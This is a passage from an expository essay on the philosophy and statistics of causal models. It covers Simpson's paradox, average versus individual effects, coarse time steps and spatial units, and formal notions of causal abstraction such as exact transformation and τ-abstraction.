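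Weinberger argues that "similarly situated" is of no practical use if it means alike in every respect except race. Unless the list of attributes is complete, one more attribute might always remove the disparity. Whether an attribute belongs on the list also depends on causal relations. If discrimination in mortgage lending is why more Black people live where public spaces are busy, then comparing only people in public spaces leaves out an effect of race that a court might care about. Dividing by every feature would mean conditioning on such mediators and on colliders, which the back-door criterion often forbids.

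### Choosing a resolution

Liu and Meng (2014), in *A Fruitful Resolution to Simpson's Paradox via Multi-Resolution Inference*, treat the level of detail as something a researcher must choose. They start by asking what would happen to a single patient with and without the treatment. This ideal comparison accounts for everything about the patient, but nobody can make it because the same patient cannot both take the treatment and go without it.

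The feasible substitute is the average effect among people who share chosen characteristics with the patient, such as age and cholesterol level. Liu and Meng call these people approximate clones. Estimating this average from the available data is a separate task with its own errors.

Clones that share more characteristics with the patient are usually a better guide to the patient, but there are fewer of them. Statisticians call this a tradeoff between bias, which is systematic error, and variance, which measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to the next. For example, suppose half the patients in a trial get the treatment and about half of all patients recover. One patient belongs to a group that makes up a sixteenth of the trial, and the treatment's effect in this group differs from the overall average by 10 percentage points. The typical error in estimating the group's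 effect (the square root of the squared bias plus the variance) is then as follows.

| Size of the trial | Estimate from all patients | Estimate from the patient's group |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 10.6 points | 14.1 points |
| 8,000 | 10.1 points | 4.5 points |

In the small trial, only 50 patients belong to the right group, so the coarse estimate is better even though it describes the wrong group. In the large trial, the fine estimate is better. The best number of characteristics to divide by depends partly on the amount of data, which is unrelated to how the treatment works.

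Liu and Meng conclude that there is "no such thing as a correct or natural choice" of characteristics. They adapt a remark by the statistician George Box about models and say that all choices are wrong but some are useful. But they exempt the choice that singles out the individual. They deny that any feasible grouping is correct, yet they judge every grouping by how well it approximates the individual case. Someone who believes the finest level is privileged could accept all of this.

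The clones must also be matched on characteristics that the treatment does not change. Suppose a new treatment lowers cholesterol by 20 mg/dL. A treated patient who measures 240 afterwards started at 260, whereas an untreated patient who measures 240 started at about 240, so the two are not comparable. Liu and Meng think the later measurement is still useful, because it carries some information about the patient's earlier condition. They propose classifying patients by a pair of values, the one they would have with the treatment and the one without it. The treatment does not change this pair, though a researcher can observe only one of the two values for each patient.

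They apply the idea to Lindley and Novick's table of 80 cases, replacing plant height with blood pressure after treatment and assuming the treatment was assigned at random. The treatment's overall advantage of 10 percentage points in recovery is then the correct average effect, although treated patients recover less often than untreated ones at both normal pressure (60% against 70%) and low pressure (20% against 30%).

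Liu and Meng try to find out more by assuming that the treatment never leaves anyone with low blood pressure who would otherwise have had normal pressure. Since 10 of the 40 treated patients have low pressure, a quarter of the population would have it either way. Similarly, 10 of the 40 untreated patients have normal pressure, so a quarter would have that either way. The treatment raises the pressure of the remaining half. The data do not determine the effect in each of these groups, because 30% of untreated patients with low pressure recover, for example, but these patients are a mixture of two types. If both types recover at the same rate, and likewise for the treated patients with normal pressure, the estimates are

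The treatment's effect is −10 points for people whose pressure is low with or without it, +30 points for those whose pressure it raises, and −10 points for those whose pressure is normal with or without it.

Their weighted average is again 10 points. A doctor who could predict a patient's type, perhaps from a genetic test, might therefore withhold the treatment from half the population. But the estimates depend heavily on the assumption of equal rates. Without it, the effect among patients whose pressure the treatment raises could be anything from −5 to +90 points.

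Liu and Meng use this reasoning to support what they call Simpson's Warning, which cautions against coarse comparisons when the paradox appears. In their analysis, a reversal means that the estimated effect has one sign among patients whose blood pressure the treatment changes and the opposite sign among the others. An average over all patients then hides the fact that some should take the treatment and others should not.

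The warning suits this example, but a reversal does not prove that the effect varies. Suppose the cholesterol treatment raises everyone's chance of recovery by 2 points, and the chance is 5 points lower for each additional 20 mg/dL of cholesterol a patient had before treatment. In a large randomised trial, treated patients recover 2 points more often than untreated ones. But at any level of cholesterol after treatment that occurs in both groups, treated patients recover 3 points less often, because they started 20 mg/dL higher. The association reverses even though the treatment helps everyone equally and the undivided table gives the right effect. The warning is therefore a good reason to look for differences between patients, but not a reason to trust the divided table.

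### Are average effects genuine?

Philosophers have also looked for a division that reveals what a cause does. Cartwright (1979) argues in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* that causal laws cannot be reduced to laws of association, which state only how often things occur together. An effective strategy for bringing something about requires causal laws, because associations can mislead, as Simpson's paradox illustrates.

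In Cartwright's example, smoking may be associated with less heart disease if smokers exercise more than non-smokers. Suppose smoking raises the risk from 5% to 10% among people who exercise and from 25% to 30% among people who don't. If 80% of smokers exercise but only 20% of non-smokers do, then 14% of smokers get heart disease, compared with 21% of non-smokers.

Cartwright's solution is the requirement mentioned earlier, that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every causally homogeneous context, where people do not differ in the effect's other causes. She tried to keep causal claims objective by replacing an arbitrary choice of groups with a single division that the causes themselves determine. This division is not the finest possible, because it separates people who exercise from people who don't, but not people born on a Monday from people born on a Tuesday, unless that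 makes a difference to heart disease.

The requirement is strict. Cartwright noted that swallowing an acid poison generally causes death, but not if one also swallows an alkali poison that neutralises it. Taken literally, the requirement would make it false that acid causes death in a population where a few people have taken both. A gene that protected one smoker in a million would also make it false that smoking causes heart disease.

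In 1984 the philosopher John Dupré proposed giving up the requirement and accepting average effects. A treatment that harms only people born prematurely would then count as a cause of heart disease in a mixed population, because it raises the average risk there. Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober had already dismissed the average effect in 1983 as a "sorry excuse for a causal concept".

There are reasons to be suspicious of averages. Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery by 40 points in people with a certain gene and lowers it by 10 points in everyone else. In a town where 30% of people have the gene, the average effect is 0.3 · 40 − 0.7 · 10 = +5 points, even though the drug harms most people there. In a town where 10% have the gene, the average effect is 0.1 · 40 − 0.9 · 10 = −5 points. The drug works the same way in both towns, so the average seems to reflect the mix of people as much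 as the drug.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2015 result by Weinberger, who co-wrote the entry. If a cause has a positive average effect in a population, and one divides the population by a variable that the cause does not influence, the effect must be positive in at least one group. As in the causal sure-thing principle, the average effect is a weighted sum of the groups' effects, so it could not be positive if none of them were. The same argument applies when one divides that group again, so a positive effect remains somewhere however many such variables one adds. These divisions therefore cannot show that a positive average effect was never real by making it disappear in every subgroup, as an association can.

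The result does not hold in the other direction, because an average effect of zero can conceal a benefit to half the population and an equal harm to the other half. Further division can therefore reveal effects that an average hides, but it cannot show that a real average effect was an illusion. This guarantee does not extend to associations such as those among the sheep and goats.

The encyclopedia takes this to vindicate Dupré against Eells and Sober. The example does show that average effects are real and that the two towns do not contradict each other. Experiments would find the drug beneficial on average in one town and harmful on average in the other. Neither average is more truly the drug's effect than the other.

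But an average effect can be real and still give a patient very little information. In the 80 cases above, the treatment raises the recovery rate from 40% to 50%. It might do this by curing 10% of patients and harming nobody, or by curing 50% and harming the 40% who would have recovered without it. Liu and Meng calculate that up to four ninths of the patients for whom the choice matters could be better off untreated. The overall rates alone cannot distinguish these possibilities in any trial that gives each patient only one of the options.

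Thinking about individuals can therefore help even when the aim is to estimate an average. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, suggest that researchers who need a realistic guess at an average effect should first consider a distribution of effects. The average is then a summary of the individual effects rather than an alternative to them.

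In 2010, the philosopher Denis Walsh argued from Simpson's paradox that natural selection is statistical, not causal. In his example, a correlation in a population disappears when one splits the population in two. Jun Otsuka and colleagues replied that the size of a population can affect the fitness of its members. Splitting a population into smaller ones changes the causal situation, whereas dividing data by sex or age only sorts the same individuals into groups.

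### What the paradox implies about levels

Simpson's paradox shows that the more detailed of two tables is not always the better guide to a causal effect. Some level of detail could still be privileged, partly because dividing the data by a variable is different from including that variable in a causal model.

A doctor who divides patients by their blood pressure after treatment may get the treatment's total effect wrong. But a doctor whose model includes blood pressure, with the right arrows and probabilities, can calculate the total effect correctly by not conditioning on blood pressure. If nothing else affects both blood pressure and recovery, the same model also yields the direct effect and the effect through blood pressure. A model with only Treatment and Recovery yields only the total effect. In the M-structure, too, only the more detailed graph shows why one should not condition on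 the collider. The paradox therefore gives no example of a correct detailed model that is wrong about something a coarser model gets right.

Someone who believes in a privileged finest level can accept Pearl's whole analysis by holding that a complete causal model would be the true one and that the average effects in various populations would all follow from it. The coarse figures do not determine the fine ones. For example, a farmer who knows that lightning hit 7 of the 11 dark sheep, and that 7 of the 11 have stripes, can tell only that it hit between 3 and 7 of the striped ones.

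Someone who thinks that no level is privileged would expect genuine effects in both coarse and fine groups, but so would someone who thinks that the coarse effects follow from the complete model. The fact that average effects are genuine therefore doesn't show which view is right either. For example, an early comparison of Covid-19 deaths found that a larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, but that within every age group the share was larger in China. Both statements are true, and both follow from a single table of cases and deaths by country and age.

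The paradox concerns adding variables, not merging their values, so it also gives no direct reason to prefer or avoid a description in terms of doses or molecules. To show that no level is privileged, one would have to argue that no complete causal model exists, or that a coarser model can be better for some purposes even if a complete and correct one is available.

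## Why does every causal model leave detail out?

The causal models that scientists use are far from complete, partly because of what a variable is. If a complete causal model existed, every coarser model might follow from it, and there would be a case for privileging the finest level.

Mathematically, a variable is a function that gives a value to every possible state of a system, and it usually gives many states the same value. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World*, give the example of a cancer model that records only whether a person smokes. The value "smokes" covers both people who smoke one cigarette a day and people who smoke forty.

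Suppose a more detailed record lists how many cigarettes a person smoked on each day of one week, up to 20 a day. There are 21<sup>7</sup>, or about 1.8 billion, possible records. The weekly total has only 141 possible values, and a variable for whether the person smoked at all that week has two. All but one of the possible daily records count as "smoked". Even the daily record leaves out the brand, how deeply the person inhaled and the time of day.

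McDonald's *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* sets out three conditions that causal modellers usually take for granted. First, the values of a variable must exclude one another, and second, they must cover all the alternatives. Together, these conditions make a variable a partition, which places every possibility in exactly one group. Third, different variables must stand for distinct things. Being crimson guarantees that an apple is red but does not cause it to be red, so "crimson" and "red" should not be two variables in one model.

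In a model with arrows, each variable has to leave something out. A variable that put every possible history of a system in its own group would fix the value of every other variable, which would leave nothing distinct for it to affect. But a long enough list of variables, with one for every particle at every moment, might together distinguish every possible history and so leave nothing out.

Real studies omit detail in several ways at once. Suppose researchers ask 10,000 people once a year whether they smoke, and compare rates of heart disease by county. They leave out some variables, such as blood type, and merge the values of others, such as the number of cigarettes smoked, which they reduce to smoker or non-smoker. They also pool individuals by using one probability of disease for all smokers. A risk of 20% could mean that every smoker has a 20% chance of disease, or that a fifth of smokers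 are certain to get it. Yearly questions can miss that someone gave up in February and started again in November, and county averages hide differences between streets.

Merging values is harmless under some conditions, because the merged variable still has a definite effect. But the choice of time step or spatial unit can change which causes or associations a researcher finds.

### Steps in time

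Imagine that someone switches a boiler on or off at random every minute. The boiler affects the room's temperature a minute later, and the temperature also depends on what it was a minute earlier. A slow thermometer shows the temperature of a minute ago. In suitable units,

Room(t) = ½ · Room(t−1) + Boiler(t−1) + chance

Reading(t) = Room(t−1)

The graph has the arrows Boiler → Room, Room → Room and Room → Reading. The boiler affects the reading only through the room.

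Now suppose that a researcher records all three variables only every second minute. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Reading(t) = ½ · Room(t−2) + Boiler(t−2) + chance

In these data, the reading depends on the boiler even when the last recorded temperature is held fixed, so the graph needs an arrow from Boiler to Reading. The temperature a minute ago, which nobody recorded, also affects both the current temperature and the current reading, so it is a hidden common cause.

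The example follows one by Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization*, a team that includes Danks. They give a general rule for data recorded every u steps, provided that influences along different paths do not exactly cancel:

1. X has an arrow to Y if the original graph has a path of exactly u arrows from X to Y.
2. X and Y have a hidden common cause if some variable reaches both of them by paths of the same length, and that length is less than u.

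Hyttinen and colleagues warn that someone who ignores the time step might try to control more variables than necessary. Keeping the room at a steady temperature is enough to control the thermometer, but someone reading the two-minute graph might think they also have to control the boiler.

The extra arrow in the two-minute graph is correct, however, for interventions that last an instant. If someone sets the room's temperature at one recorded moment and then lets it change freely, the boiler's state at that moment does affect the reading two minutes later. The arrow is misleading when the intervention lasts the whole two minutes. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables the model includes, and at which times.

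A coarser time step can also make it impossible to recover the finer graph. Suppose two shops each set today's price by copying the other's price from yesterday, with a small random change. An inspector who visits every second day finds that each shop's price depends on its own earlier price and not on the other's. If each shop instead copied its own price from yesterday, with random changes of the same size, the inspector's data would have the same probabilities. So no number of visits on alternate days could reveal whether the shops influence each other. Danks and Sergey Plis proved in 2013 that the finer graph is generally underdetermined in this way, even when the researcher knows how many steps each measurement skips.

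In brain scanning, for example, functional MRI tracks blood flow and oxygen in regions of the brain. Abavisani, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Graph Recovery in Neuroimaging through Answer Set Programming*, note that scanners take a measurement every one to three seconds, while neurons interact within milliseconds. Their method searches for the finer graphs that could have produced the coarse graph recovered from the scans. In a test on 300 random graphs, with only every second, third or fourth step recorded, it typically returned about 50 candidates that fitted almost equally well. Most methods do not allow for skipped steps. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, found that both classical and recent methods are sensitive to the sampling rate.

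The right time step for a causal model may depend on its variables. Research on learning causal structure from slow measurements seems to favour a privileged level, because it assumes that a system has a true causal timescale that the measurements obscure. *Constraint-Based Causal Structure Learning from Undersampled Graphs* (Abavisani, Danks, Calhoun and colleagues, 2022) states that understanding a system depends on causal relations at that timescale. But its estimates for the brain give different timescales for different variables. If brain activity has steps of about 100 milliseconds, a scan every two seconds records one step in 20. Yet each small block of tissue in a scan contains eight to ten layers of neurons, so influence between blocks could take as long as a second, and the scan would then record every other step.

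### Units of space

Sachdeva and Fotheringham (2023), in *A geographical perspective on Simpson's paradox*, studied 19,832 house sales in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. They fitted one model to the whole county and then a local model around each house, giving nearby sales more weight. All the models accounted for floor area, distance to the waterfront and several other variables. In the county-wide model, prices were about 0.1% higher for every 10% increase in a house's age. In most of the local models that found a significant association between age and price, older houses were worth less.

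They explain that the county model mostly compares districts, and the older districts, such as parts of Seattle, are more desirable. The local models instead compare houses within a neighbourhood, where buyers prefer the newer ones.

Associations also changed at different scales for different variables. Higher unemployment went with lower prices in most places but with higher prices near Lake Sammamish, where technology companies were expanding. When Sachdeva and Fotheringham merged the data into grid squares, this exception disappeared once the squares were about 450 metres wide. The association between age and price changed only at about 1.5 kilometres. Squares one kilometre wide would therefore hide the exception for unemployment but not the local pattern for age.

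Sachdeva and Fotheringham conclude that neither model is incorrect, because they answer different questions. This is true of the associations, but a particular causal question can still favour one model. For example, an owner may want to know how ten more years of ageing will affect the price of a house. The house will stay in the same district, and district is a confounder for this question, so the local comparison is the better guide. Someone who only wants to know which parts of the county are expensive can use the county-wide pattern.

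The position of the boundaries matters as well as the size of the units. Suppose a square region has four districts with equal populations, and researchers measure pollution and asthma on simple scales.

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| North | Pollution 1, asthma 2 | Pollution 2, asthma 1 |
| South | Pollution 3, asthma 4 | Pollution 4, asthma 3 |

Across the four districts, the correlation between pollution and asthma is +0.6. If a health agency merges the districts into northern and southern halves, the more polluted half has more asthma (3.5 against 1.5), but if it merges them into western and eastern halves, the more polluted half has less (2 against 3).

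Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proved that with three or more zones, someone who sees the data can draw boundaries that produce any correlation from −1 to +1, whatever the correlation at the fine scale. The proof assumes that the region can be divided without limit and that the two quantities are not exactly linearly related. In a simulation with a fine-scale correlation of +0.35, grouping 400 small units into 20 connected zones gave correlations from −0.95 to +1.00, depending on where the boundaries were drawn.

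Huang also proved that, for compact zones and quantities that vary smoothly across the map, halving the diameter of the largest zone cuts the main part of the maximum error to a quarter. Correlations computed from small, compact zones therefore approximate the fine-scale correlation well, which fits the view that coarse figures are imperfect substitutes for fine ones. But even the fine-scale correlation is only an association, which a confounder such as income could distort.

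### Would a complete physical model leave nothing out?

One might object that these omissions only reflect the limits of instruments and budgets. A complete physical model would give the state of every particle and field at every moment and the laws that connect them, so it would skip no steps and merge no districts. If all coarser causal facts followed from it, it would seem to be the privileged model.

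However, it is doubtful whether such a model would contain causes. In 1913 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that advanced sciences replace causal laws with equations. He wrote that when bodies attract one another by gravity, "there is nothing that can be called a cause" or an effect, only a formula.

*Causal Fictionalism* (Eagle 2023) gives two reasons for this doubt. One is that fundamental laws generally have no direction in time. Under such laws, the state of a region constrains what came just before it as much as what comes just after, whereas causes come before their effects. Stipulating that only earlier states count as causes would add something to the laws.

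The other reason is that the laws of physics do not connect one small event to another. In relativity, what happens at a point depends on everything from which light could have reached it. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres in a second, so predicting what will happen at a point one second from now requires the present state of everything within that distance, more than three quarters of the way to the Moon. If any part of that region is left out, something in it could change the outcome. Nobody can manipulate a cause of that size, and the laws do not single out any smaller part of it as the cause.

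Eagle gives the example of mosquito nets, which reduce malaria. The laws of physics allow an outside process to tear a net open just as a mosquito arrives. These laws do not imply that we can ignore such cases, so they do not by themselves imply that nets work.

A natural reply, which Eagle takes from Adam Elga, is to assign a probability to each possible state of the surroundings. Situations in which something destroys the net are then very unlikely, so the laws and the probabilities together imply that hanging a net makes a bite less likely. Causal claims could then be grounded in physics even if causation is not a fundamental physical relation. Eagle himself suggests fictionalism, on which we keep using causal models because they guide action well, without taking them as literal descriptions of reality.

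Elga's addition would partly support the view that one level of abstraction is privileged. If the probabilities are facts about the world rather than just expressions of human ignorance, then a single physical description determines the effect of every well-defined intervention. But to turn that description into a causal model in the sense used here, someone must still choose which regions and quantities to treat as variables and which changes to count as interventions. For example, the same physics gives one causal graph if the variables describe neurons and another if they describe blocks of brain tissue.

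Kinney and Lombrozo take a similar position in a footnote. They do not assume that a process has a unique, most fine-grained representation. They assume only a probability space, which is a set of possible states with probabilities for groups of those states, and they define the variables of every causal model on it. They start from this position rather than argue for it. One could reply that the probability space is itself the finest description, but it has no arrows, so it would still not be the finest causal model.

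Scientists often look for more detail than a bare causal claim provides by asking for a mechanism, such as how a drug works. But a mechanism for the influence of X on Z is usually a chain such as X → Y → Z, which replaces one causal claim with two and requires choosing another variable, Y. Eagle quotes an account by Woodward on which a mechanism consists of parts whose behaviour one could in principle change independently. Deciding what the parts are is again a choice of variables.

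One can ask for the mechanism behind each new arrow, but the explanation must eventually rest on a causal claim stated without a further mechanism. People knew that one object can push another long before they knew that electrons in the two objects repel each other. The later explanation is deeper and may predict cases that the earlier one could not, but it is still a model whose variables leave out most of what the electrons do.

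### Accuracy relative to what is possible

In the longer paper, *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, McDonald argues that even the accuracy of a causal model is relative. The argument concerns actual causation, the relation between a particular event and its cause. Many philosophers analyse it with causal models. They hold, roughly, that one event caused another if some accurate and suitable model implies that changing the first would have changed the second.

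McDonald's main example is a pigeon called Alice, who pecks only at scarlet things. She lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks it. A model of this case could have two variables, one for whether the chip is red and one for whether Alice pecks. Such a model implies that if the chip were red, Alice would peck. This is true if we hold fixed what the factory makes, because any red chip in the yard would be scarlet. But it is false if the chip could have been any colour, because Alice would ignore a crimson one.

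The model is therefore accurate relative to one range of possibilities and inaccurate relative to another. McDonald calls such a range a modal profile, and argues that causation is also relative to it. The chip's being red caused the pecking relative to what the factory makes, but not relative to every physically possible colour. McDonald holds that once the range is fixed, "it is in no sense up to us what causes what". This view is realist about causation but denies that there is a uniquely correct causal structure. According to McDonald, we prefer some ranges to others because they are more useful.

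McDonald gives two answers to the possible objection that the relativity would disappear in a universal model, one that covered every way things could have gone. The first uses a cylinder of gas with a plunger on top that can be locked or left free, a device that Daniel Hausman, Reuben Stern and Naftali Weinberger described in 2014.

| | What determines the volume | What determines the pressure |
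|---|---|---|
| Plunger locked | The position of the plunger | The volume and the temperature |
| Plunger free | The pressure and the temperature | The weight on the plunger |

Locking the plunger reverses the causal arrow between volume and pressure, so no single graph of these variables is correct for both the locked and unlocked plunger. McDonald concludes that a universal model is impossible.

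That conclusion may be too strong, because the table describes the gas after it has settled. A model with short time steps could treat the lock as one more variable. At each moment, the volume and temperature would determine the pressure. The pressure, the weight and the lock would then determine how the plunger moved, and so the next volume. The arrows would be the same whether the plunger was locked or free. The cylinder shows that two coarse models cannot always be combined into one, but it does not rule out a finer model that could replace both.

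McDonald's other answer is that a universal model would make almost everything a direct cause of almost everything else. McDonald argues that physics does not rule out that a car parked near Seattle in 1932 could have travelled through a wormhole to Wuhan and killed the first Covid-19 patient before the virus spread. If every such possibility counts, the parked car was a cause of the pandemic. This is a good reason not to use the universal model to decide what caused the pandemic, but it doesn't show that the model is inaccurate. A defender of the finest level could accept that the car was a cause in a very weak sense, and use probabilities to explain why it can be ignored.

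The fact that variables merge possibilities is not enough to establish McDonald's relativism. "Red" covers scarlet and crimson, so the effect of making the chip red depends on which reds are possible. But in this example a finer variable removes the problem. If the values are "scarlet", "another red" and "not red", the model implies that Alice pecks only when the chip is scarlet, and this is correct whichever colours the factory makes. Coarse-graining alone therefore makes only the coarse model's accuracy relative.

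More detail would not settle the matter either, because even a complete record of what every particle did does not show what could have happened instead. That requires a range of alternatives, and an obvious choice is everything the laws of physics allow. McDonald's relativism therefore depends on denying that this widest range is the only correct one, and the strongest reason McDonald gives for denying it is the example of the parked car.

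## When does a coarse variable have a definite effect?

Researchers once thought total cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease, and they tested this by assigning patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some of these experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced heart disease, according to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017). In 2004 the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used the case to illustrate what they called ambiguous manipulations. Changing total cholesterol is ambiguous because a diet can change its two main parts, harmful LDL and protective HDL, in any proportion.

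In an invented example, a person's risk rises by 0.2 percentage points for each unit of LDL and falls by 0.1 points for each unit of HDL. Five diets each raise total cholesterol by 20 units.

| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 0 | +20 | +4 points |
| +15 | +5 | +20 | +2.5 points |
| +5 | +15 | +20 | −0.5 points |
| 0 | +20 | +20 | −2 points |
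| +40 | −20 | +20 | +10 points |

If a share s of the increase comes from LDL and the rest from HDL, the risk changes by

20 · [0.2 · s − 0.1 · (1 − s)] = 6s − 2

percentage points, which is positive when LDL accounts for more than a third of the increase and negative when it accounts for less.

This resembles Simpson's paradox, in which the overall success rates depend on the mix of men and women in each group. Here the effect of total cholesterol is a weighted average of the effects of LDL and HDL, and the weights depend on the diet. Randomisation solves Simpson's problem, but two perfectly randomised trials of different diets could still find different effects of total cholesterol, because each diet itself determines the mix of LDL and HDL. So do(total = 200) has no definite result until someone specifies how the total is brought to 200.

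A variable without a definite effect can still be useful as evidence. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) points out that total cholesterol also includes a third kind, VLDL, and that LDL and VLDL are very hard to measure directly. Doctors therefore estimate a patient's LDL from total cholesterol, HDL and the level of certain fats in the blood.

Many everyday causal claims have the same ambiguity. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) gives the example of reducing traffic on a road. A strict speed limit would send some drivers onto other roads, whereas better public transport would not, so "reducing traffic on this road" has no single effect on traffic elsewhere. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) uses the cholesterol case to warn brain researchers, who also must choose which variables to construct from their measurements.

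### Exact transformation

Rubenstein and colleagues propose a test for whether a coarse causal model agrees with a finer one. The test requires a function τ (the Greek letter tau) that computes the coarse variables from the fine ones, for example by adding LDL and HDL. It also requires a list of permitted interventions on the fine model and a rule ω (omega) that assigns a coarse intervention to each of them. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if, for every permitted intervention i,

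the distribution of τ(X) after do(i) in the fine model = the distribution of Y after do(ω(i)) in the coarse model

where X stands for all the fine variables and Y for all the coarse ones. In other words, intervening and then coarse-graining must give the same probabilities as coarse-graining and then intervening. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) states a similar requirement for models that start from probabilities instead of equations.

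Total cholesterol fails this test if doctors can set LDL and HDL separately. Setting LDL to 120 and HDL to 50 gives a total of 170, and so does setting LDL to 100 and HDL to 70. The risk is 6 points higher in the first case, but the coarse model represents both cases as the same intervention, do(total = 170).

The rule ω must also meet two conditions. Every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one permitted fine intervention, so that someone could carry it out. And if one fine intervention adds to another, the same must be true of their coarse counterparts. Suppose one lamp is always on unless someone switches it off, and a second lamp is sometimes on. Switching off the second lamp leaves exactly one lamp lit, and switching off the first as well undoes nothing. A coarse model that only counts lit lamps violates the second condition, because it would represent these steps as "set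 the number to one" and "set the number to zero", which conflict.

Some coarse variables have a definite effect even when the fine-grained variables they summarize have different effects. Suppose two taps water three plants. A litre from one tap makes the plants grow by 1, 2 and 3 cm, and a litre from the other makes them grow by 4, 1 and 1 cm. Either way, a litre adds 6 cm of growth in total. The average growth therefore depends only on the average amount of water from the taps, although the growth of each plant depends on which tap the water came from.

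Rubenstein and colleagues prove the general result for linear models. If there are n causes and m effects, and one unit of any cause adds the same total amount a to the effects, then raising the average cause by one unit raises the average effect by an/m. For the plants this is 6 · 2/3 = 4 cm per litre. (Rubenstein and colleagues print a/m, but averaging their equations gives an/m.)

They also prove that a model with no causal loops can leave out variables that nobody intervenes on. A model of a drug and heart disease can omit the chemical through which the drug works and still give the drug's total effect. It can also omit a confounder, as long as it records that the remaining variables have a hidden common cause.

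A model of a system that has settled down can be an exact transformation of a model that follows it step by step. In the boiler example, the room's temperature each minute was half the previous temperature plus contributions from the boiler and from chance. If those contributions stay constant, the room settles at the temperature where

Room = ½ · Room + Boiler + chance, so Room = 2 · Boiler + 2 · chance

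This coarse equation correctly predicts what happens if someone leaves the boiler at a fixed setting, but not what happens if someone switches it on for a single minute.

### Averages and totals

Which interventions are permitted matters just as much for averages over places or people. In an example from Huang, a zone has two units of equal size. Lowering a cause by 1 lowers the outcome by 2 in one unit and has no effect in the other. If the cause is pollution and the outcome is illness, a city could lower the zone's average pollution by 1 in three ways.

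| Change in pollution | Change in average illness |
|---|---|
| −1 in both units | −1 |
| −2 in the sensitive unit only | −2 |
| −2 in the other unit only | 0 |

Huang (2026) proved exactly when such an average has a definite effect, assuming that effects are linear and units do not influence each other. If the city may change pollution in any pattern, the average has a definite effect only if pollution has the same effect in every unit. If the city may only change pollution by the same amount everywhere, the average always has a definite effect, equal to the weighted average of the effects in the units.

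Correlations across zones can take almost any value, depending on where the boundaries are. But if a change is uniform within each zone, the average of the zones' causal effects, weighted by zone size, is the same wherever the boundaries are. Only the differences between zones depend on the boundaries. Merging places can therefore change the correlations without changing the average causal effect.

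Summing over many units can also preserve or distort the associations from which researchers infer causal graphs. Biologists often measure gene activity in bulk, as a total over many cells. Suppose that in each cell, gene Y influences genes X and Z, which do not influence each other. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) proves that if the influences are linear and the same in every cell, the totals for X and Z are independent conditional on the total for Y, just as in a single cell.

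The result can fail if the influences are not linear. If X and Z respond to the square of Y's activity in each cell, two cells with activities of 1 and 1 produce a total response of 2, while two cells with activities of 2 and 0 produce a total response of 4. The total for Y is 2 in both cases, but the totals for X and Z are higher in the second. The totals for X and Z can therefore remain associated even when the total for Y is fixed, so a researcher with only bulk data might wrongly infer a further causal link between X and Z.

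### Stricter definitions

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue that exact transformation is too permissive. In an extreme case, two unrelated models, such as one of the tides and one of an election, can each be an exact transformation of the other. This can happen if neither model permits interventions and the background conditions are certain, so that each model has only one outcome. The function τ then maps every state of the tides to the actual result of the election, and a similar function maps every state of the election to the actual state of the tides.

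Beckers and Halpern therefore define a uniform transformation, which must work for every probability distribution over the fine model's background conditions. This excludes the tides and the election, which match only because the background conditions never vary.

A uniform transformation can still hide causal differences in the rule ω. In one model, a second lamp copies the first, and the only permitted intervention is to switch the first lamp on or off. In another model, the lamps are not connected, and the only permitted intervention is to switch both to the same state. If ω pairs these interventions, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although only the first has a causal arrow. A supposedly coarse model can even contain detail that the finer model lacks, such as a master switch that is never off.

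Beckers and Halpern exclude these cases with τ-abstraction, in which the function τ determines the rule ω. A fine intervention counts as setting a coarse variable to some value only if τ maps the fine states it allows onto exactly the coarse states with that value. If τ leaves the lamps' states unchanged, switching the first lamp in the fine model must correspond to switching the first lamp in the coarse model. Every coarse state must also correspond to some fine state, which rules out the unused master switch.

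A τ-abstraction may still permit only some interventions, and this can give total cholesterol a definite effect on risk. For example, if doctors can only set HDL to 50 and LDL to a level of their choice, each total corresponds to one pair of levels. Strong abstraction instead requires the coarse model to allow every intervention on its variables, and the fine model to allow every intervention that has a coarse counterpart. Total cholesterol then has no definite effect, because every pair of levels that adds up to a given total counts as a way of setting it.

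Strong abstraction also excludes some useful models. Suppose a picture has 100 × 100 black or white pixels, and two coarse variables count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the picture, so the counts can differ by at most 2,500. Nobody can set one count to 5,000 and the other to 0, so the coarse model does not allow every intervention on its variables.

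Another example is a model that replaces an object's mass, speed and height with its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass does not restrict either energy to a particular value, since the speed and height could be anything, so the definition treats it as no intervention on the energies. But doubling the mass of a given moving object doubles both energies, so the coarse model's prediction is wrong. Beckers and Halpern note that the energies still form a sensible τ-abstraction if mass, speed and height can only be set together.

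Their strictest notion, constructive abstraction, is a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable summarises a separate group of fine variables. The coarse model omits any fine variables left over. The picture and energy examples are not constructive abstractions, because the upper-left pixels contribute to both counts and mass contributes to both energies.

In Beckers and Halpern's election example, two advertisements influence 99 voters, who fall into three groups of 33. The members of each group respond to the advertisements in the same way. A coarse model can replace the 99 individual votes with three group totals, and the final count with the name of the winner. With a suitable list of interventions, the coarse model is a constructive abstraction of the detailed one. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful notion in practice, but they think weaker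 notions suit some applications better.

### Approximate abstraction

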